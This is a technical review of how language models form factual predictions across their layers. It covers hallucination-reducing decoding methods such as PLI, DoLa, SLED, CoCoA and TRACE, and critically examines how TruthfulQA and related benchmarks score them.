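# Reducing hallucinations by adding layers inside a language model, and what this shows about where facts are formed

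## Background: layers, intermediate predictions and tests of factual accuracy

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Such models can answer questions, but they also hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or unsupported. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the Moon. When the prompt contains no source text, the answer has to come from the model's parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training.

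The usual remedies for hallucination are to give the model documents to consult (retrieval) or to train it further (fine-tuning). A smaller group of methods instead changes a finished model's layer stack, the sequence of processing stages that text passes through from input to output. *Expanding before Inferring* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the central one, premature layers interpolation (PLI). PLI creates new layers by blending the weights of neighbouring ones and inserts them into the stack, on the theory that a longer stack gives the model more steps in which to get a fact right. Whether that theory is sound depends on where in the stack facts form.

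### From prompt to next token

The running example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State, a case taken from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The right answer is Olympia, and a plausible wrong answer is Seattle.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding step then looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is the token's first hidden state, $h_0$. Each layer turns the current hidden state into a new one of the same length, up to $h_{32}$.

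Inside a layer, two blocks work in turn. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, so that the last position of the prompt, where the answer has to appear, can take in "capital" and "Washington". The feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each position separately, with no view of the others. Both blocks work on a normalised copy of the hidden state, rescaled to a standard size, and both add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Sun writes layer $\ell$ as

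$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(u_\ell)).$$

The two added terms together are the layer's residual update, $r_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. It follows that

$$h_{32} = h_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{32}.$$

The last hidden state is a running total of what the layers add, so a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. An inserted layer adds one more term to this total and changes the input of every layer above it, so the later terms change too.

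After layer 32 the model normalises the hidden state once more and passes it to the output head, a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the state by a row gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which yields probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{32})).$$

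In greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, the model picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again to choose the next one.

### Read-outs

The output head can also turn the hidden state after an earlier layer, such as layer 15, into a next-token prediction, because that state also has 4,096 numbers. A read-out is a prediction decoded this way from an intermediate hidden state, and the technique is also called early exit or the logit lens. Sun defines the read-out as $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)$, leaving out the final normalisation that many other researchers keep. In Llama models, normalisation divides the vector by its overall magnitude and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Skipping the division only sharpens or flattens the distribution, but skipping the weights can reorder the tokens. Because Sun's read-out of $h_{32}$ omits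 normalisation, it differs from the model's actual output, and *CHAIR* records 33 read-outs per token (one for the embedding and one for each layer) with the actual output as a separate number.

Matching dimensions do not guarantee that a read-out makes sense. Chuang and colleagues explain that read-outs from intermediate layers can work because of the residual connections. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the state changes gradually and still resembles what the head normally receives. Read-outs work much better in the higher layers than in the lower ones. In Sun's examples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read-outs from the lower half are close to uniform over the vocabulary, so they carry almost no information about the answer, and nearly all the change in the predictions happens in the upper half. Similarly, in the Olympia example, Seattle keeps about the same probability throughout,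 while Olympia becomes more probable in the higher layers.

An uninformative read-out, though, could mean either that the fact has not yet reached that position or that it is there in a form the output head cannot decode. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, offers evidence that the second can happen. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions to which Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. Rana then checked whether a new question's hidden state was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. The match rate was 32% at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and it later reached 94%. The late-layer rate stayed at 94% even after Rana removed from the hidden states every direction that the output head uses to score the answers' names. So a hidden state can contain information about the coming answer in directions that a read-out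 ignores. A blank read-out is therefore only weak evidence that information is absent, although a clear one is good evidence that it is present.

### Three causes of a hallucination

A model that answers "Seattle" may never have stored the right answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates this case from the one where a model has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. To study the role of layers, we need to divide the second case further. The fact may be stored in the weights but not reach the hidden state at the answer position, which is a failure of recall. Or it may reach that hidden state but be overridden by something else before the output.

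Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models have not stored a fact. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. Among smaller models, Gemma3-1B lacked 85% and Gemma3-27B lacked 23%. PLI's test models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters, are closer in size to the Gemma models, so missing knowledge probably accounts for a fair share of their errors.

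The strongest models failed to recall facts more often than they failed to store them. Without writing out any reasoning, they could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts. A model might generate the statement that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to identify the band when asked who played a first gig there. The test is strict, since a fact counts as known only if the model passes four questions about it, two in each direction. Rana found a similar pattern with a looser test. For 60% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, it picked the right option in multiple choice in at least three of four orderings of the options. Blind guessing would do this for about 5% of questions, and Llama-3.2-1B did it for 6%.

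Recognising an answer shows that something about it is in the model's weights, but not whether the model had recalled it when writing its own answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from a model's hidden states. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The same limit applies to this result, the paper's most striking, because the researchers had added the right answer to the list of candidates.

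Direct evidence for the third cause comes mostly from questions in languages other than English, where a read-out can show the answer in the wrong language. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced the errors of Llama-3.2-3B on such questions. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer reached the top of the read-outs around layer 21 of 28, but the model still failed to give it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never reached the top. *PolyFact* (2026) gives the example of a Spanish prompt on which the read-outs rank "London" high but the model fails to produce "Londres". *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) likewise found that wrong answers overtook right ones in the final layers, during the switch to the output language. It is much less clear from these studies how often an answer is lost this late when question and answer are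 both in English, because the step that fails in them is largely translation.

Changing the layer stack by blending or repeating existing weights cannot fix the first cause of hallucination, because it cannot supply a fact that training never stored. At best, it can make the model less confident in a wrong guess.

Failed recall is the natural target for extra layers, since each one adds another round of attention and another MLP pass. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason in writing before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those not stored, which suggests that extra computation helps recall. However, written reasoning sends every new token through every layer and lets the model build on its own words, while one inserted layer lengthens a 32-layer pass by about 3%.

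If a model's middle layers hold the correct answer but the model loses it before the output, the model needs a change near the top of the stack that preserves that answer. Extra layers could do this in principle, but they could also make it easier for a wrong answer to replace the correct one.

### The two meanings of "premature layer"

A premature layer is any layer before the last. The term entered this literature with DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which scores a token by how much its probability rises between a premature layer and the final one. Chuang and colleagues use "the premature layer" for the specific layer whose prediction the method subtracts, and call the final layer "mature". Chen and colleagues use "premature" for intermediate layers in general, including the new ones that PLI inserts. DoLa uses a premature layer's prediction as an example of what to avoid, whereas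 PLI adds premature layers to improve the result.

### Four benchmarks

Chuang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues test their methods on the same four public benchmarks.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health and law. Each question has a set of true and a set of false reference answers, and in the multiple-choice version a model does well by giving the true ones more probability.

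*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACTOR, which uses true sentences from Wikipedia (2,994 examples), news reports (1,036) and expert answers (236). The researchers used a language model to write three false variants of each sentence. The model under test passes an example if it gives the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than all three variants, so guessing scores 25%.

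*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that do not spell out the steps needed to answer them. Answering the title question, for example, requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, then comparing the dates.

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 math word problems. GSM stands for "grade school math", although Chen and colleagues describe the level as graduate school. The model writes out its working, and its answer counts as correct if the final number is right.

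Only TruthfulQA and FACTOR test facts directly. The false answers in TruthfulQA are typically ones that the training text makes likely, so a model may have stored both the truth and the myth and choose the wrong one. FACTOR is closer to a plain test of whether a model prefers a true statement to a similar false one, but its news portion contains articles written after the training data of the models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested. Those models had to judge partly from the preceding text and general plausibility. StrategyQA mixes facts with inference, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. GSM8K hardly tests stored facts because its problems include the numbers that the model needs, so a higher score would reflect better arithmetic or reasoning.

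### MC1, MC2 and MC3

Researchers report three scores for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. All three are computed from $s(a)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to a reference answer $a$ as a continuation of the question, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The options never appear together in the model's input. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's makers, describes the calculation of MC1, one of the three scores, in this way and recommends a newer two-option version of the test.

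Let $T$ be the set of true answers to a question, $F$ the set of false ones, and $b$ the true answer that the benchmark labels as best. For one question,

$$\mathrm{MC1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(b) > \max_{f \in F} s(f) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} e^{s(a)}}$$

$$\mathrm{MC3} = \frac{\text{number of } t \in T \text{ with } s(t) > \max_{f \in F} s(f)}{|T|}$$

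MC1 records whether the best answer ranks above every false one. MC2 is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that rank above every false one. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all questions.

These are Sun's definitions, and *SH2* (2024) also defines MC1 as comparing the labelled best answer with the false ones. MC2 is the score that Lin and colleagues originally proposed for the multiple-choice task. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), however, describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, which would replace a continuous share with a yes-or-no result for each question.

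Take an invented question, "What is the capital of Washington State?", with these probabilities:

| Answer | Label | Probability | Beats every false answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | true, best | 0.30 | yes |
| The city of Olympia | true | 0.06 | no |
| Seattle | false | 0.20 | – |
| Spokane | false | 0.04 | – |

The best answer has a probability of 0.30, higher than Seattle's 0.20, so MC1 is 1. The true answers' probabilities add up to 0.36, out of a total of 0.60 for all the answers, so MC2 is 0.60. One of the two true answers is more probable than both false ones, so MC3 is 0.5. "The city of Olympia" is less probable than Seattle largely because it is longer, and each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. FACTOR avoids much of this effect by averaging over tokens.

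If Seattle's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.32, MC1 and MC3 both drop to 0, while MC2 falls only to 0.36/0.72, or 0.50. Chuang and colleagues call MC1 a "winner takes all" metric that is more sensitive to fluctuations. On the full benchmark, one question changing this way lowers MC1 by about 0.12 percentage points.

A weakness of MC2 is that it depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every $s(a)$ in the original example squares the probabilities and raises MC2 from 0.60 to 0.69, although the answers stay in the same order. Sun multiplies *CHAIR*'s scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that the factor doesn't affect MC1 or MC3. A method that replaces log-probabilities with another score, as DoLa does, can therefore improve its MC2 without moving any true answer above a false one.

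## Reading the predictions of premature layers and contrasting them with the last

A read-out takes little extra compute, because the model has already computed the hidden state. Researchers first used read-outs to see how a prediction forms from layer to layer. DoLa and several later methods also use them to change which token the model outputs next. These methods don't change the model's layers or weights, so if they make its answers more factual, the unmodified model must already have had the better answer at some layer. Whether they succeed depends on what a read-out measures and on how researchers score the answers.

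### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the plain read-out described above, with the final normalisation kept. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied it to GPT-2 in 2020 and found that the read-outs moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The state after an intermediate layer lacks only the residual updates from later layers, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

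The output head was trained on states that include the later layers' updates. If those updates have a non-zero average, the head relies on that average, and the logit lens leaves it out by skipping those layers. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions, and Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the hidden states often change sharply at the final layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

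Readable output can still be misleading. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens over others across all texts, and its average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits. A token that gains probability at a certain depth may therefore do so whatever the prompt.

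The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained adapter for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train each adapter to reproduce the model's final distribution, without labels for right and wrong answers. The resulting read-outs were less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. However, a trained adapter might pick up some correlate of the final answer that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens and erased them from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, an erasure's effect on the lens and its effect on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

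Even a faithful tuned lens shows only how early the model's eventual answer becomes predictable, whether that answer is right or wrong. It doesn't show which layer retrieved the fact, because attention may have copied it from an earlier position in the text.

Plain read-outs can be much further off. Chen and colleagues scored TruthfulQA with read-outs from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got an MC1 of 26.83, against 43.13 from the final layer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, MC1 was 25.36 at layer 30 and 55.26 at the final layer. The last two of the 32 layers probably serve mostly to convert the hidden state into a form that the output head can decode. They seem less likely to supply most of the models' ability to tell true answers from false ones, because Rana found that the hidden states of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B revealed the coming answer from about layer 15.

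### Names settle later than function words

DoLa grew out of an observation about LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Chuang and colleagues compared each read-out with the final prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}.$$

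The JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they share no tokens.

The researchers asked the model which Nigerian first won the Nobel Prize, and in what year. For the tokens in "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the JSD stayed high into the top layers, so the prediction was still changing there. For words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the JSD became very small from the middle layers on.

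A larger test used about 3,250 passages of news text with the names marked. For each token, the researchers recorded which even-numbered layer's read-out differed most from the final layer's. Summing their figures puts that layer between 20 and 30 for 59% of the tokens in names, but for only 22% of other tokens. For 76% of the other tokens it was layer 0, the embedding, as one would expect if the prediction approaches its final form step by step.

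Chuang and colleagues' measurements show that predictions for names change late. They suggest that the top layers are injecting factual knowledge, but this is a stronger claim than the measurements support. A general change of format near the output can't explain the pattern, because it would show up at function words too, but the difficulty of predicting names might. Belrose and colleagues found that the questions Pythia-12B took longest to learn during training were also the ones whose predictions settled in the latest layers. This held on all 11 tasks they report, including sentiment classification, which has little to do with stored facts. The names in a news story are often impossible to guess from the preceding text, so predictions for them may keep changing even if the top layers aren't adding facts.

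### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa adapts contrastive decoding, an earlier method that favours tokens whose probability is much higher under a large model than under a small one. DoLa replaces the small model with a premature layer of the large model.

The user first fixes a set of candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B, these are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half of the model, and the user chooses the half using validation data. The upper half worked better for TruthfulQA, and the lower half for FACTOR and GSM8K. At each position in the text, DoLa computes the read-out $q_j$ of every candidate layer and selects the layer $M$ with the greatest JSD from the final distribution $q_N$. The idea is that the model's prediction changed most after layer $M$, so the layers after it had the best chance of adding knowledge.

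Next, DoLa discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. Each remaining token $v$ gets the score

$$F(v) = \log\frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)},$$

and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities.

Take the question about the capital of Washington State again, with invented probabilities, a vocabulary of five tokens and two candidate layers:

| Token | Layer 18 | Layer 28 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 18 | DoLa probability |
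|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.450 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Olympia | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
| Tacoma | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Spokane | 0.249 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 (discarded) |
| teapot | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0 (discarded) |

DoLa contrasts the final layer with layer 18, because layer 18 has a JSD of 0.114 from the final layer and layer 28 has only 0.011. The cutoff is a tenth of 0.45, or 0.045, which removes "Spokane" and "teapot". Exponentiating a log ratio gives back the ratio, so the new probabilities are 1.0, 7.0 and 0.6 divided by their sum, 8.6. Greedy decoding would answer "Seattle", but DoLa answers "Olympia". Without the cutoff, DoLa would answer "teapot", because tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios.

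The same arithmetic can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question asks for the largest city in Washington State. Seattle has a probability of 0.60 at both the premature and the final layer, while Olympia rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Olympia clears the cutoff of 0.06, and its ratio of final to premature probability is 8, against 1 for Seattle, so DoLa answers "Olympia". The final probabilities determine which tokens pass the cutoff, but DoLa ranks those tokens only by this ratio. It therefore helps when the correct answer becomes probable only in later layers, and does harm when the correct answer is already probable at the premature layer and a plausible competitor is still gaining. The cutoff prevents this error only if the correct answer is so much more probable than its competitors that none of them passes.

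### Results on the first LLaMA models

On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6 to 32.2 and MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8. The MC1 gain means about 54 more of the 817 questions were answered correctly. In free-form answers to TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.2% on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR and from 60.1% to 64.1% on StrategyQA, but fell from 10.8% to 10.5% on GSM8K. Decoding took 1% to 8% longer, depending on model size.

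The larger models gained much less on MC1. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 28.3 to 28.9 and the 65-billion one from 30.8 to 31.1, while the 33-billion one fell from 31.7 to 30.5. But MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points on all three. The 65-billion model also improved on GSM8K, from 51.2% to 54.0%.

The control experiments by Chuang and colleagues are more informative about where facts form than the headline scores. In one, DoLa always subtracted the read-out of layer 0, which depends only on the most recent token because no attention has taken place yet. On LLaMA-7B, MC1 still reached 31.6, nearly the full gain. Always subtracting layer 30 gave 34.5, higher than the score with DoLa's own layer selection. Both contrasts raised MC1 by 6 to 9 points, although the first spans the whole stack and the second only the last two layers. The gain on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that facts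 enter at any particular depth.

The choice of layer mattered more on FACTOR. With a randomly chosen premature layer, the three larger models did worse than with no contrast. LLaMA-7B still gained 1.7 points on the news portion, a little under half of its gain with DoLa. DoLa cut GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the news portion from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that a model this small, with 335 million parameters, stores too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

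### Why MC2 can rise when the top answer stays the same

DoLa's log ratios have a different scale from log-probabilities, and a change of scale can raise MC2 considerably even when the model's top answer is false. If a model gives the false answer "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 and the true answers "Olympia" and "The city of Olympia" 0.10 and 0.02, MC1 is 0 and MC2 is 0.12/0.52, or 0.23. Halving every log-probability takes the square root of each probability, so the three values become 0.63, 0.32 and 0.14. Their order hasn't changed and MC1 is still 0, but MC2 is now 0.42. Shrinking the log-probabilities to zero would raise it to 0.67, because two of the three answers are true.

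In evaluating DoLa, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax after the contrast for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and for no other test, because the scores were better without it. On LLaMA-7B, leaving it out raised MC2 from 52.2 to 63.8 but MC1 only from 31.9 to 32.2. Half of DoLa's 23-point gain in MC2 over ordinary decoding therefore came from this step. The omission also changed the ranking of some answers, since MC3, which depends only on order, rose from 28.2 to 32.1. MC1 is the safer score for comparing DoLa with ordinary decoding.

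### DoLa on later models

Chen and colleagues used DoLa as a baseline for PLI and also combined the two methods. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa against their own method on five newer models. The table shows each score without and with DoLa.

| Model | Tested by | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 |
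| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chen and colleagues | 43.13 → 42.96 | 61.26 → 65.76 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Chen and colleagues | 55.26 → 52.19 | 72.08 → 77.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 39.41 → 38.19 | 58.84 → 58.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 45.65 → 45.78 | 65.61 → 65.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 38.31 → 21.30 | 57.23 → 49.74 |
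| Qwen2.5-14B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 39.78 → 29.87 | 60.03 → 53.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 42.72 → 23.38 | 61.76 → 48.00 |

DoLa did not notably raise MC1 on any of the seven newer models. MC1 fell by the equivalent of about one question on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 25 questions on the older Mistral model, where MC2 rose by 6 points. On the Qwen models, MC1 fell by 10 to 19 points.

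Results on free-form answers are similar, with one exception. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 37.8% to 44.1%. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 42.7% to 27.5%, although its answers became more truthful, because it declined to answer 54.5% of the questions, up from 22.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of Qwen2.5-14B's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 48.3% to 39.0%. CodeLlama-7B solved 32% of a set of programming problems without DoLa and 14% with it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K hardly changed, going from 70.6% to 71.3%.

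*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) collects further losses from other papers. One comes from *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a rival method and reported that Mistral-7B's combined score on TruthfulQA dropped from 53.8% to 42.9% with DoLa.

Most of these tests were run by people presenting a competing method, who had little reason to tune DoLa carefully. Subbalakshmi and colleagues contrasted the last layer with layers in the upper half of the model on every task, although Chuang and colleagues had found the lower half better for GSM8K and FACTOR. That could explain some of the damage on programming and Natural Questions, but not the MC1 results on TruthfulQA, where Chuang and colleagues also used the upper half.

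Poor read-outs may explain the losses on Qwen. DoLa relies on the plain logit lens, which works well on some model families and badly on others. Contrasting the last layer with a garbled read-out adds noise to every token's score. Running DoLa on the same models with a tuned lens would test this explanation.

### SLED: using every layer

Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) draws on all layers instead of choosing one to subtract. It compares the final layer's logits with those of the earlier layers to estimate what the model "really" knows, and then nudges the final logits towards that estimate. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes the nudge as an approximate gradient step with two main settings, the number of top tokens to adjust and an evolution rate $\alpha$ that controls the size of the step. If $p$ is the model's output and $\hat p$ the estimate, a gradient step that brings $p$ closer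 to $\hat p$ changes each logit as follows:

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \alpha\,(\hat p(v) - p(v)).$$

Suppose a model gives Vancouver a probability of 0.50 and Victoria 0.40 as the capital of British Columbia, while the estimate from all layers gives them 0.30 and 0.60. With $\alpha = 2$, Victoria's logit rises by 0.4 and Vancouver's falls by 0.4. Victoria goes from 0.8 to 1.8 times as probable as Vancouver. Unlike DoLa, SLED keeps the final logits as its starting point, so a small $\alpha$ limits the harm from a bad estimate.

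The cities come from *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), an article on SLED by two of its developers at Google. It describes the method as taking a weighted average of the predictions from all layers. Its other example is a word problem about six toys at 10 tokens each, with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", an ordinary model tends to continue with "=" and leaves out the discount. Many intermediate layers instead predict "x", which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

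That example goes against the reasoning behind DoLa. The intermediate layers correctly predict "x" but the last layer does not, so "x" has lost probability between them. If DoLa contrasted the last layer with one of those intermediate layers, it would lower the probability of "x" even further.

Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED's accuracy was up to 16% higher than that of the original model and DoLa on two difficult datasets, with about 4% more decoding time than DoLa. The method needs tuning, however. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that SLED's code had to be updated for newer models, with help from its original team, and that the best settings on GSM8K had to be searched for separately for each model. The paper also gives an example of an error that SLED did not fix. Asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could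 take part in the Paralympics, the model correctly explained that the games are for athletes with disabilities but concluded that he could not, missing that he has a disability. Reweighting the layers could not have supplied that fact if no layer had recalled it at the position where it was needed.

### Methods that do not assume that later is better

Belrose and colleagues found a clear case where earlier layers do better than the last. They gave three models worked examples with wrong labels, then asked a new question about how two sentences relate. The accuracy of the tuned-lens read-outs peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one. The later layers evidently adapted the answer to the misleading examples. The errors therefore came from following a misleading prompt rather than from failing to recall a stored fact.

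Extrapolation methods project a model's predictions past its final layer. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the probabilities of critical tokens past the last layer and contrasts the result with a lower layer. It chooses the lower layer by its entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, so the choice doesn't depend on the final layer as it does in DoLa. Another method, by He and colleagues, fits a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and uses it to adjust the prediction, with reported gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

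If Olympia's logit has been rising by 0.5 per layer while Seattle's has stayed flat, extending both trends by two layers increases Olympia's lead by one point. PLI is meant to have a similar effect, but it runs additional layers, whereas extrapolation runs none. Extrapolation still assumes that the trend across layers favours the correct answer, but not that the model's last layer has carried the trend far enough.

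#### CoCoA: disagreement between middle layers

CoCoA (Confusion and Consistency Aware decoding), the method of Subbalakshmi and colleagues, does without read-outs from intermediate layers. Its premise is that successful recall leaves the hidden state stable through the middle third of the stack, while a hallucination leaves it unsettled. Wherever several next tokens are plausible, the model writes a short continuation, or span, for each. CoCoA averages the hidden states over the tokens of a span $S$ to get one vector $H_j$ per layer. It then measures the disagreement between neighbouring layers $m$ to $n$:

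$$D(S) = \frac{1}{n-m+1}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\bigl(1-\cos(H_j, H_{j+1})\bigr).$$

The main version selects the span with the highest value of $\log p(S)\,(1+\alpha D(S))$. Because $\log p(S)$ is negative, more disagreement $D(S)$ lowers the score, and lowers it most for improbable spans.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CoCoA raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 37.8% to 50.2%. With $\alpha$ set to zero, which removes the layer signal, the score was still 42.2%, so about a third of the gain came from comparing whole spans instead of single tokens. In another test, measuring disagreement in layers 10 to 21 gave 48.1%, against 42.8% for all layers, which suggests that the useful signal is in the middle layers. MC1 rose from 39.4 to 45.0 while MC2 fell from 58.8 to 52.8, the reverse of DoLa's pattern in the tests by Chen and colleagues. CoCoA multiplies log-probabilities by a factor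 greater than one, so here too a change of scale may partly explain the result. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%.

The link to factual recall is still a hypothesis. Retrieving a fact means adding something to the hidden state, so it isn't obvious that a smaller change should indicate a successful retrieval. The disagreement score might instead reflect how common or how long a phrase is.

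#### TRACE: a different correction for each question

Ranade argues that middle layers are sometimes more truthful than the last layer and sometimes less. TRACE (Trajectory Correction from Cross-layer Evidence) therefore chooses its correction case by case. It needs a list of possible answers, and it computes each answer's average log-probability per token from every layer's read-out. On one TruthfulQA question, the true answer led in Qwen3-14B's read-outs through layer 39, but the false answer "21 years old" overtook it at the end. TRACE recovered the true answer by using the ranking from layer 31.

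To pick a correction, TRACE first estimates how many independent patterns of preference the upper half of the stack contains:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ measures how much of the variation between layers follows one pattern. If the layers differ only in how strongly they favour one side over the other, $d$ equals 1, as it always does with two possible answers. When $d$ is larger, TRACE looks for the layer whose favourite has the clearest lead. It adopts that layer's ranking if the final layer is uncertain and an earlier layer had a much clearer favourite.

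When $d$ is 1, the correction depends on a number computed once from the model's weights. For nine of the 15 models Ranade tested, TRACE keeps the final scores $b$, replaces them with a summary $t$ that blends several layers, or uses $2b - t$, depending on the question. Since $2b - t$ equals $b + (b - t)$, it adds a DoLa-like contrast to the final scores. For the other six models, TRACE uses the read-out of layer 0 whenever the final layer's confidence is low for every answer.

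With the same settings throughout, TRACE improved scores for all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.3 points on MC1 and 8.7 on MC2. On average, it took 2.3 times as long as ordinary scoring. The gains on TruthfulQA were smaller, averaging 6.7 points on MC1. Ranade's ablations imply that nearly all of the improvement came from adopting the ranking of the most decisive layer. That is reasonable evidence that an intermediate layer sometimes ranks the true answer higher than the last layer does.

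The largest gains were on HaluEval, where each question has one true and one hallucinated answer. Guessing would score 50%, but Gemma-3-1B started at 30.2% on the summarisation part and rose to 77.4%. A starting score this far below chance means the model systematically picked the hallucinated summaries, so reversing its choices alone would have raised the score to 69.8%.

The fallback to layer 0 is even harder to interpret as a recovery of facts. With only two answers, $d$ is always 1, so every HaluEval gain for those six models came from this fallback, including Phi-4-Reasoning's rise from 26.0% to 56.0% on summaries. The layer-0 read-out scores each token of an answer from the single token before it, and cannot take the question or the source text into account. The gains more likely arose because true and hallucinated answers are worded differently, in ways that even this read-out can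 detect. Ranade instead describes layer 0 as a more reliable earlier state of the model. The result calls for the same caution as DoLa's control experiment with layer 0, because a method can score better on a multiple-choice test of factuality without drawing on any recalled fact.

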